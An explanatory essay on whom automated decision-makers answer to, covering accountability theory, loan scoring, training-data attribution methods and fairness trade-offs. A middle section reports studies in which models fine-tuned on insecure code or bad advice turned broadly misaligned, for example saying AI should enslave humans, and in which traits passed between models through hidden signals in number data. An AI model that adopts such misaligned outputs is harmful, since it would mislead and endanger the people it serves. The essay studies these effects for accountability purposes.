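# Who or what an AI decision-maker is accountable to: its training data, its objective or its deployers

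## What does it take for a decision-maker to be accountable?

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or bail. Such a system is an automated decision-maker if its output settles, or in practice largely settles, what happens to a person. Many of these systems are built with machine learning, in which the computer derives a rule from past examples instead of engineers writing the rule themselves. Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how an automated decision-maker fits into that relationship. The system might be accountable to the examples it learned from, the goal it was trained to pursue, or the organisations that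 build and use it.

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies online for a loan to replace her van. A scoring system that the bank licenses from a software company rates the application, and a minute later the bank turns her down. She rings the branch, where the clerk can see her score but had no part in producing it. The software company has no contract with her. Its engineers wrote no rule about plumbers or vans, because the system learned to score applications from the records of earlier borrowers. Everyone involved can say that someone or something else is responsible. Who owes her an answer, and what would count as one?

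### The parts of the relationship

Much of the writing on AI now starts from the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union suffered from an accountability deficit, but thought the word was too loose and had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under Bovens's narrower definition, an actor is accountable when it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes the account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, an employer or sometimes a journalist.

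The definition excludes several things that are often treated as accountability. Publishing a web page about how the bank scores applications is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create one. Surveying customers before the bank buys the system is consultation, which comes before the conduct that needs explaining. Control is also broader than accountability, because orders and financial incentives steer behaviour without requiring anyone to explain or justify anything.

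Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only passing on information. The consequence can be a fine, a lost job, a damaged reputation or an overturned decision. It can also be mild or indirect. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and an audit office that exposes waste relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

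*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) treats the standard, the rule or aim against which the forum judges, as a separate element of accountability, which Bovens's list does not. The standard needs its own entry because different forums apply different ones. The bank's shareholders may ask whether the scoring system cut losses on bad loans, while a court may ask whether it discriminated. Bovens calls having to satisfy several such audiences at once "the problem of many eyes". Novelli and colleagues add that being accountable only to oneself is not accountability. A bank that carefully checks its scores against its own policy but reports the result to no outsider has not accounted to anyone.

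In the plumber's case, the actor might be the bank, the forum a financial ombudsman, the conduct the refusal, the standard fair lending law, and the sanction an order to reconsider. This assumes that the bank accepts that it owes an explanation. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, objects that Bovens describes settled arrangements, in which the actor and the forum already agree that the actor owes an explanation. Taken literally, the definition would let a defiant actor escape accountability by denying the obligation. Johnson instead treats accountability as a social practice that people build over time, through repeated public demands and legislation. A demand that is dismissed may be an early stage of such a practice, and Johnson places algorithmic accountability at about that stage.

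### From delegation to correction

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, arranges these elements in order as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each with a probability of being followed. First, a person or organisation delegates a task to an AI system. A forum then requests an explanation, the responsible party responds, and the two discuss the response. The forum passes judgement and imposes sanctions if it sees fit, and the developers update the system. The process can loop back if the forum finds the evidence incomplete and asks for more. It can also skip ahead, because a pointed question may prompt a repair before the forum passes judgement.

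Kun separates correction from sanction because accountability is meant to improve future conduct, and punishment and reward are means to that end. In the plumber's case, the full cycle would start with her complaint. She could then show that the bank had misread her irregular income, and the cycle would end with a ruling and a change in how the bank scores the self-employed. Kun observes that most work on AI concentrates on the request and the response, and often leaves out the discussion and the judgement. Yet it is during the discussion that the plumber would learn that the system had misread her income, and the bank would learn that its form makes that mistake likely.

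Kun argues that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", and illustrates this with clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from King John in 1215. Under the clause, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to see that the king kept the peace and liberties he had granted. If the king or his officials wronged "any man" and four of the twenty-five learned of it, those four were to go to the king or the chief justice, declare the offence and claim immediate redress. The twenty-five could back this claim by enforcing the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. The clause therefore contains a forum, a procedure for questioning and a sanction.

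Two further features of the clause are relevant to the plumber. First, a man wronged by the king did not sit in the forum and needed four barons to take up his complaint. Second, a forum needs power of its own, whatever powers its founding document grants. The sanction depended on the barons' ability to use it. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter within about ten weeks, and the reissue of 1216 left the clause out.

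Kun's account doesn't settle whether the AI system or the people behind it should be accountable. In some passages, the AI system is the agent that we should be able to question and sanction. In others, the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", meaning the people who develop or operate it. Whether a machine can be sanctioned is a separate question, but the bank in the plumber's case clearly can be.

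### Those who delegate power and those whom it harms

Even with an actor, a forum and a sanction in place, a decision-maker may answer to the wrong people. In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Agent-accountability is what an estate agent owes a client. The agent acts in the client's name, must report what he has been doing in terms she can follow, and cannot leave her to find out for herself. The client chooses the criteria for assessing him and can dismiss him if she is dissatisfied. Forensic accountability is a person's liability to have a tribunal assess his actions against an established norm, as when a court tries a deposed tyrant. It requires no prior relationship between the parties.

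*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) applies the distinction to AI. The developers and operators of a system delegate tasks to it and monitor how it performs them, much as an employer monitors an employee. People whom the system treats adversely have delegated nothing to it, but Lechterman argues that they too are entitled to demand an account and seek redress. A system can therefore be fully accountable to one group and largely unaccountable to the other. The plumber's bank can inspect the default rate every quarter and drop the software company if it rises, but the plumber can do neither.

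Lechterman's use of the distinction is more generous to injured parties than Waldron's text. For Waldron, forensic accountability "is not really accountability to anyone"; the accused answers to the law. The plumber, who has less power than the bank, must therefore identify a norm that the bank has broken and find a tribunal willing to hear her, whereas the bank, as the software company's client, can end their contract for any reason its terms allow.

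Waldron also differs from Bovens and Kun over sanctions. Waldron argues that an agent owes an account on demand even when the principal trusts him completely and is not considering dismissing him. The disagreement is limited, because Waldron's definition lets the principal sanction or replace the agent after hearing the account, and Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. A review of Waldron's paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, lists a further sense, "consumer accountability", in which a power-holder acknowledges that the views of the people affected deserve consideration. By Bovens's test, this is responsiveness rather than accountability, because the people affected cannot compel an explanation or impose consequences.

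The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, shows how much the two relationships can differ within one institution. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe a delegation model, in which those who entrusted an organisation with power hold it to account, and a participation model, in which those affected by its actions do so. The Bank does well by the delegation model. Representatives of member states make up its executive board, the major financial powers control the votes, and governments supply the money. An inspection panel checks that staff follow the board's policies. Grant and Keohane write that senior officials who badly antagonise the United States government have to resign, and give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example.

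People affected by the Bank's loans had much weaker means of holding it to account. The Bank talked with non-governmental organisations and justified its policies on its website, which puts its reputation at some risk but gives nobody a vote. Environmentalists who objected to Bank-funded dams in the 1980s exerted pressure through the domestic politics of member states, which are the Bank's principals. The Bank's officials and their critics are therefore arguing about accountability to different groups. The officials correctly point out that they answer to supervisors and states, and the critics correctly reply that they do not answer to the poor.

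Lechterman summarises the finding by calling the Bank "remarkably unaccountable" to those affected, which is harsher than Grant and Keohane's own description of participatory accountability there as "less formalized". The Bank's accountability has also changed since 2005. The political scientist Ranjit Lall finds that over three decades it has set up stringent versions of almost every newer type of mechanism that goes beyond oversight by states, while smaller institutions have largely kept the old model. An organisation can evidently add the missing accountability relationship under enough pressure.

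Still, "those affected" is hard to define. Grant and Keohane note that if being affected were enough to earn a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The problem is milder for automated decisions about individuals, because the system processes an application or a file with a name on it. The plumber is affected in a strict sense, since the system made a decision about her.

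### Why power over others calls for an account

Why should the bank have to answer to her at all, if its scoring is accurate and its profits are sound? The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, starts with power. One agent has power over another when it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires and the other cannot do the same in return. Lenders who use AI to decide on loans exercise this kind of power, as do public bodies that allocate housing or visas.

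Lazar measures such power by its degree (how much is at stake), its scope (how much of a person's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Software tends to increase all three, most visibly concentration. In the past, no one person could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, can now do so by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. If every bank in the plumber's town licensed the same scoring system, a design choice at one software company would affect her at all of them.

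In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that good results alone do not justify power over others. Whatever its holder uses it for, such power is in tension with individual freedom, with people's standing as equals and with their ability to govern themselves collectively. Lazar therefore asks what the power is for, how it is exercised and who holds it. Accountability mainly concerns how power is exercised. Lazar holds that rules limit the powerful only if someone can challenge what they decide and, in the end, replace them.

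Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives a right to exercise power. On that view, if a scoring system is accurate, the plumber is owed nothing more. Lazar concedes that when a decision is right on its merits, the person affected will often have no valid complaint. But the wider political community still has one, because its members are entitled to settle who exercises power among them and how. Lazar therefore thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to that community, and that any reasonably competent citizen should be able to establish whether power is rightly held and used within its limits. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar finds it hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet even this test of publicity.

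A duty to the public only partly helps the plumber. A bank could meet this duty by explaining its scoring system as a whole, without telling her why it refused her. Other philosophers, including Kate Vredenburgh, base the duty to explain on the rights of the individual. The two positions are compatible, and Lazar presents them as complementary, but they require different explanations and forums.

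### How a learned system comes to decide

How the system reached its score determines what such an explanation could contain. Johnson uses the textbook case of a program that learns to recognise cats. Engineers give it pictures, each marked "cat" or "not a cat". The pictures are the training data, and the marks are their labels. The program uses these to work out how to sort pictures it has never seen, and the programmers do not know exactly how it does this.

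A credit-scoring system can learn in the same way. Its training data might be the records of 50,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and employment history, and a label of 1 if the borrower repaid or 0 if not. The system starts with arbitrary internal numbers, its parameters, and uses them to estimate each borrower's probability of repaying. A formula then measures the error in each estimate. One common formula squares the gap between estimate and label, so for a borrower who defaulted, an estimate of 0.9 gives an error of 0.81 and an estimate of 0.6 gives an error of 0.36. The average error over all the records is the objective, the quantity that training reduces. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly, measures the average again, and repeats this until the average stops falling.

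The objective is always something a computer can calculate, but people usually care about something harder to measure. Repayment within the recorded period is a measurable proxy for being a good credit risk. Lazar makes the same point about the systems that choose what social media users see, whose engineers must decide what they want to achieve and then pick a measurable quantity that may represent it badly.

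A lending decision depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose, as well as on the estimated probability of repayment. Suppose the system gives the plumber a 0.80 probability of repaying, and the bank earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £5,000 on one that goes bad. The bank breaks even where 1,000 × p = 5,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, or about 0.83, so it refuses her. If the bank could recover more from defaulters and lost only £3,000 on each, the break-even point would be 0.75 and it would lend her the money for her van, even though the training data, the objective and her application would be the same.

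This is why it helps to distinguish between the organisations. The developer builds or trains the system (European Union law says "provider"), and the deployer uses it on the people affected. Sometimes one organisation is both. Here the software company chose the data and the objective, and the bank chose the cut-off. A large language model, which learns from vast quantities of text to produce text of its own, involves more contributions. Lazar lists the layers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023: the training data, the initial training, further training on examples and on feedback from people and computers, and the filters and other software around the finished model. Any of these might explain a given output. When so many people contribute, it can be hard to find anyone who knew or controlled enough to deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

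### Four things that "accountable to" can mean

When people say that an AI system is accountable to something, they may mean what caused its decision, what standard the decision has to meet, who may question it, or who bears the consequences if it was wrong. These can all be different in a single case.

The plumber was refused because of the records of earlier borrowers, the training that turned those records into a score, and the bank's cut-off. Lazar distinguishes explaining what caused an act from giving the reasons that justify it. "Borrowers with irregular incomes defaulted more often" may correctly explain where her score came from, but it doesn't establish whether the bank was entitled to treat her that way.

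To judge the refusal, the plumber needs a standard, and standards can conflict. The refusal may be profitable and based on a score that is accurate on average, but still be unlawful. Somebody must also apply the standard. This person or body, called the forum, may ask questions and has a right to a reply. It matters whether the forum is the bank's risk department, a regulator or the plumber herself. Finally, there must be a sanction, and it must fall on a party that could have acted otherwise. If the bank only reprimands the clerk who read out the score, nobody who could change the scoring has any new reason to do so.

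Kun recounts a case from Houston in which these four were badly separated. The city's school district used a proprietary algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' progress on standardised tests, and relied on the ratings when it dismissed teachers or awarded merit pay. The cause of a rating lay in software that neither the teachers nor the district could inspect. The standard was growth in test scores. No one could usefully question the ratings, and the consequences fell on the teachers. The district had adopted the software to make teachers accountable, and stopped using it only after about ten years and a court victory by the teachers.

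## Can training data explain a decision or answer for it?

The Houston teachers never learned what had produced their ratings. For a machine-learning system, the training data seems the obvious place to look. To find out why the plumber scored 0.80, someone could examine the 50,000 loan records the system learned from. If the records are accurate and relevant, the score has a basis, and if they are wrong, someone can correct them.

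Tracing a decision to training data works in simple cases. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for tracing methods, includes training data in which the researchers changed "Italy" to "Canada". A model trained on the altered text names Canada as the country where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. For each altered name, the researchers removed the ten examples that a tracing method ranked as most influential. After retraining, the model made such mistakes less often. The altered examples explain the error and can be traced to whoever altered them.

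### Retraining without a record

The most direct way to trace a score to a training record is to delete that record, retrain the system on the rest and compare the two scores. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Testing every record behind the plumber's score would take 50,000 rounds of training.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Instead of deleting a record, they calculate how the system's parameters would shift if the record counted very slightly less in the average error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for the case where the output of interest is the model's error on a test question. Written for any output φ, it is:

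I(z) = ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training record, φ is the output being investigated, such as the plumber's score, and L(z) is the system's error on the record. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes, so ∇L(z) and ∇φ measure how sensitive the error on the record and the score are to each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average error curves as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the record's gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger where the average error is nearly flat. The raised T means that the last step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing I(z) by the number of records gives the estimated change in φ if someone deleted z.

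Suppose the scoring system gave every self-employed applicant the same score, θ, and had learned it from five self-employed borrowers, four who repaid (label 1) and one who defaulted (label 0). Training with squared error sets θ to the average label, 0.80. The error on the defaulter is θ², which has a gradient of 2θ, or 1.6. H is 2, and ∇φ is 1 because the score is θ itself. The defaulter's influence is therefore 1 × ½ × 1.6 = 0.8, and dividing by five gives 0.16. The formula predicts that the plumber would have scored 0.96 without the defaulter. Retraining gives 1.00, since the other four all repaid. If one of the borrowers who repaid is removed instead, the formula predicts a score of 0.76, and retraining gives 0.75.

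The bank lends above about 0.83, so in this example the plumber was refused a loan because of one stranger's default. Suppose instead that there were fifty self-employed borrowers, of whom forty repaid. Her score is still 0.80, and the estimate is more accurate, with the formula and retraining both giving 0.816 once a default is deleted. But no single record now accounts for the refusal. Deleting two defaults would bring her exactly to the bank's break-even point, and deleting any three of the ten would get her the loan. Sindlinger and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out comparisons, which can miss the combined effect of a group of records.

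### How well tracing works on large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers rarely train neural networks, the kind of system behind large language models, that far. A model with a billion parameters would also have a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so practical methods replace H with an approximation that takes less computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that the technique performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this partly to the approximations, but also argued that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

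Newer methods do much better on some versions of the problem. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They tested the method on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, using Google's small language model Gemma-2B. They repeatedly left out a random 1% of the fine-tuning data, retrained the model, and compared its actual errors with the errors MAGIC had predicted. The correlation was 0.97, while two established methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as they removed more data. Tracing a single output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is a lot for a lender that refuses thousands of people. The experiment covered only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger body of text on which Google had first trained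 the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom had to hold the randomness in training constant to get this result. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that retraining on identical data therefore generally produces a different model. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that, for a typical test image, an image classifier's output varied between training runs on the same data with about 3.4 times the variance that came from changing the data. In two language tasks the ratio was 0.19 and 0.39. The data might therefore explain only part of the plumber's score.

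Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether tracing finds the right text. They trained pairs of small language models from the same starting point. One model learned from a full collection of text. The other learned from the same collection without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many that mentioned only one. For facts that only the first model learned, they checked whether tracing led back to the sentences that mentioned both halves. With the best method, these made up at most 35% of the ten sentences ranked most influential, and at most 26% when the models learned from Wikipedia. Most of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Tracing did better on grammar, reaching 86% for one construction. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and results may differ at scale, but the researchers warn that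 mistaken tracing could lead to "unwarranted blame".

The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its text supported, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of them. The filters may have missed some phrasings, but a model can apparently often reach a correct answer by other routes. When it does, the answer may not depend on the sentence that states the fact.

Tracing a fact to its source documents is also harder when many documents repeat it, as with the fifty borrowers. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B model, so they knew which documents had supplied each fact. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when fifty did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues found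 that the standard methods average a document's influence over all its words, though only a few of them carry the fact. Counting only the highest-scoring words, and using an error measure that gives more weight to words the model already predicts confidently, raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search also did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive.

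Methods for tracing a model's answer to its source in the training data have improved, but unevenly. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested such methods on nine language models trained on a made-up encyclopaedia. The best method placed the right source among its top ten candidates about 52% of the time, against 37% for the best text search. That would help an investigator decide where to look, but a tribunal could not safely base a finding on it.

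### When the content of the data does not reveal its effect

Even a perfect ranking of influential training examples would not explain why they had the effect they did. Two results published in *Nature* in 2026 show how hard that can be to work out.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model's behaviour broadly worse. The effect did not appear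 when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code, for instance for teaching purposes. Someone checking the dataset could have found every security flaw without foreseeing the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a survey in which experts did not foresee it either.

Researchers can partly explain a model's behaviour by tracing it to particular training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth cut it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores clearly captured some of the examples' effect, but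 the model stayed badly misaligned whichever fifth the team removed. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another, and the team could not establish what made them influential.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, achieved a larger effect by targeting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, instead of whole examples. They fine-tuned models on flawed medical advice but stopped them learning from the tokens that their method identified as most responsible for misalignment. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In the Llama model, the responsible tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty, and disproportionately few were medical terms. A reviewer who checked only the medical facts might have missed the more important problem, the overconfident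 wording.

Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data can produce a plausible but wrong explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the model features behind misaligned behaviour to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those human-written pages did not make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that another model had written based on the same content did.

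The other *Nature* result concerns data with no visible connection to the behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on only the correctly formatted sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models.

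Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model or closely matched ones. They prove that when the two start with identical parameters, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data will generally move the student towards whatever the teacher had learned. A tracing method might correctly rank the number sequences as highly influential, but a person reading them would find nothing about owls.

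It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in models whose parameters are public, the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, and usually weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. They regard it as too fragile to be a dependable way of passing on traits. But they could not examine the OpenAI models in which it is most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

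### Documentation and the people behind the records

Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where data and models come from, as well as how models behave. Someone who knew that a misaligned model had written the number sequences would have reason to distrust them, however harmless they looked. Dataset documentation is meant to supply this kind of information by recording who gathered a dataset and why, where the examples came from, how people labelled them, and what was left out. A common form is the datasheet, named after the sheets that come with electronic components.

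Documentation can also reveal missing data, which influence functions cannot do because they score only the records in the dataset. If the 50,000 loans included hardly any self-employed borrowers, the plumber's score would be unreliable even though no individual record caused the problem, and one line in a datasheet could disclose the gap.

It could also show how many people shaped the data. In the plumber's case, bank staff decided which earlier applicants got loans, and only those applicants' repayment could be observed. Other staff entered incomes and marked each loan as repaid or defaulted. Engineers at the software company chose which lenders and years to include and what to predict, which was repayment. Large models often depend on longer and less careful chains of work. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes data that developers scrape from the web and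 label using rules of thumb or non-expert crowd workers, often on budgets too small for quality checks. Increasingly, other models generate the training examples, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.

People can make mistakes when they document training data. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, which examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that licences were widely misattributed. A licence is one of the easier things to record about a dataset, so these errors give little reason to trust harder entries, such as how labellers settled doubtful cases.

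### Whether the data can answer

Suppose that tracing worked perfectly and showed that three defaults during a recession had pushed the plumber's score below the cut-off. She would know more about what caused the refusal, but she would have nobody to question. The records contain no reason why a recession should count against her. The three borrowers owe her no explanation and probably do not know that their loans are in the dataset.

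No one can sanction a record either. The software company can delete it, and the experiments on altered facts and bad advice show that deletion can change a model's behaviour. In Kun's terms, this is correction without sanction. Deleting the record may help the next applicant, but it gives the company no new reason to choose its data more carefully.

The training data does not fully explain the refusal either, because the refusal also depended on the bank's cut-off. Holding the data accountable would hide the bank's choice of cut-off and let the bank present its own decision as a fact about earlier borrowers.

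A defender of tracing decisions to training data can accept that the data cannot answer for them. The purpose of tracing is to find the people who should, since somebody collected, labelled or selected every record. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, similarly distinguishes "attribution", which is working out who is responsible, from "accountability", which is holding them responsible.

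*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of tracing designed for this purpose. It traces a model's behaviour to a stage of development, such as the initial training or a later round of fine-tuning. A stage's effect is the difference between how the finished model performs on a given input and how it would have performed without that stage's changes. The method estimates this difference without retraining the model. In tests on image classification and toxic text detection, it identified stages at which models had picked up misleading correlations. Where different companies carry out different stages, this could lead an investigator to a company more directly than tracing the behaviour to one training record among millions.

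This is the best case for tracing, and it makes the data important evidence. But causing a harm is different from being at fault for it. Tracing the harmful answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment would identify the people who supplied the insecure code. A company that had fine-tuned a model on such code by accident, before anyone knew of the effect, would have caused the same harm without being able to foresee it. Influence scores also can't show how to divide responsibility among several companies.

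A more immediate obstacle is that most of these methods need the model's parameters and training data, which the software company holds. The plumber would have to rely on an analysis by the company she is challenging, unless a tribunal could order the company to open its records to an independent expert. A tribunal with that power could ask the software company why it had included loans from a recession, and the bank why it had relied on a score that depended on those loans.

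## Can an AI system be accountable to the truth?

Perhaps an automated decision-maker should be accountable to the facts rather than to anyone's wishes. Anyone with access to later records can compare its predictions with what happened. If a bank's system gives a group of applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 80% of them repay, the estimate was sound, whatever the bank or the applicants would have preferred.

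Accountability to the truth is an attractive idea because decision-makers often go wrong by trying to please people. Loan officers favour their friends, and AI systems that learn from people's ratings can learn to flatter the raters. The facts about who repaid a loan don't change when an important customer complains. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) describes "techno-optimists" who are confident that AI will eventually treat people more fairly than humans do, partly because it is more objective. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a similar claim for its chatbot, Grok. In a lawsuit reported in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), the company says it developed Grok "to answer only evidence and reason". The United States government now asks for truthfulness in the language models it buys.

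Truth could be the standard in an accountability relationship but not the forum, because a forum must be able to question a bank or order it to reconsider. The proposal therefore depends on whether the facts can establish whether these systems' decisions are correct, and on who gets to check the decisions against the facts.

### Questions that the facts leave open

A lender can check the answer to "Will this borrower repay within five years?" once the five years have passed. Only parts of the question "Who deserves the last hospital bed?" have answers that anyone can check.

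Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. A system estimates that a 30-year-old woman has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed and a 60% chance without it. For a 70-year-old man, the figures are 50% and 10%. If they survive, she can expect to live another 50 years and he can expect to live another 10. Doctors can check all these estimates against the records of similar patients.

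The bed adds 40 percentage points to the man's chance of survival and 30 to the woman's, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives should give it to him. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life should give it to her, since the expected gain is 15 years (0.3 × 50) for her and 4 (0.4 × 10) for him. Two doctors could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to count lives or years. Better data might change the estimates, but it could not settle that disagreement.

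Susienka adds that even a correct decision can wrong the person it concerns. On this view, a patient denied life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake, and a machine does not provide that even when it reaches the same conclusion as the experts.

Lending also involves both prediction and choice, as the bank's cut-off showed. Susienka describes a bank whose system is meant to keep out risky borrowers, even if that means turning away some safe ones.

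The same distinction arose in February 2024 with the image generator in Gemini, Google's AI model. To avoid the stereotyped pictures that earlier generators had produced, Google had added hidden instructions that encouraged diversity. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, Gemini drew a racially diverse group. Photographs from the period show that this was wrong, but no photograph can establish what "a scientist" should look like. Susienka points out that a system working only from historical images would probably draw white men. Those pictures would be faithful to the images, but leaving the data alone would still have been a choice, because Google could instead have represented the people who work in science today.

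### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were correct. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 loan applications and refuses the other 400, and 540 of the 600 borrowers repay. The lender can truthfully report that 90% of its loans were good, but it never learns whether the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions determine which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

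The lender decided 940 of the 1,000 cases correctly if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, but only 540 if all of them would have repaid. Its records would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to determine where between 54% and 94% its accuracy lies.

A bad loan appears in the accounts as a loss, which a manager will probably ask about, but a mistaken refusal leaves no such record. The lender therefore directly sees only the mistakes that are reasons to lend more strictly. If it trains its next system on the 600 loans, that system will learn mostly about the kinds of people the lender already accepts. A lender that turns away nearly everyone with an irregular income will collect very little evidence that could prove it wrong about the plumber.

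The lender could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400, and 30 repay. It would then estimate that 300 of the 400 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 50. At the plumber's bank, the 30 good loans would bring in £30,000 and the 10 bad ones would lose £50,000, so the experiment would cost £20,000. It would also leave ten people with debts they could not pay.

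It would also give the bank and the applicants reason to prefer different true statements. These applicants' repayment rate of 75% is below the bank's break-even point of about 83%, so the bank could conclude that it was right to refuse them as a group. Yet about 300 of them would have repaid.

Other institutions have less freedom to experiment. A court can hardly release defendants at random to find out which are dangerous. Even where an experiment is practical, someone must be willing to pay for it, and a profitable lender has little reason to do so unless a regulator or a court insists.

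### Equally accurate scores with unequal errors

Now suppose that every outcome is known. A tool labels defendants as having a high or low risk of rearrest, and researchers follow two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, the police later rearrest 80% of those labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of members rearrested, which is 50% in group A and 35% in group B.

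| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 100 | 50 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 400 | 600 |
| Correct predictions | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| False alarms among people not rearrested | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |
| Misses among people rearrested | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 350 (43%) |

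The tool is equally accurate for both groups, and its labels mean the same thing in each. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are 2.6 times as likely as those in group B to receive a high-risk label. The tool also misses a much larger share of the people who are rearrested in group B than in group A.

These differences follow from the base rates. Let b be the base rate, v the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and t the share of rearrested people to whom the tool gave a high-risk label. The false-alarm rate, f, is then:

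f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B about 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 0.08. If v is the same for both groups but b differs, f and t cannot both match across the groups unless every high-risk label is correct.

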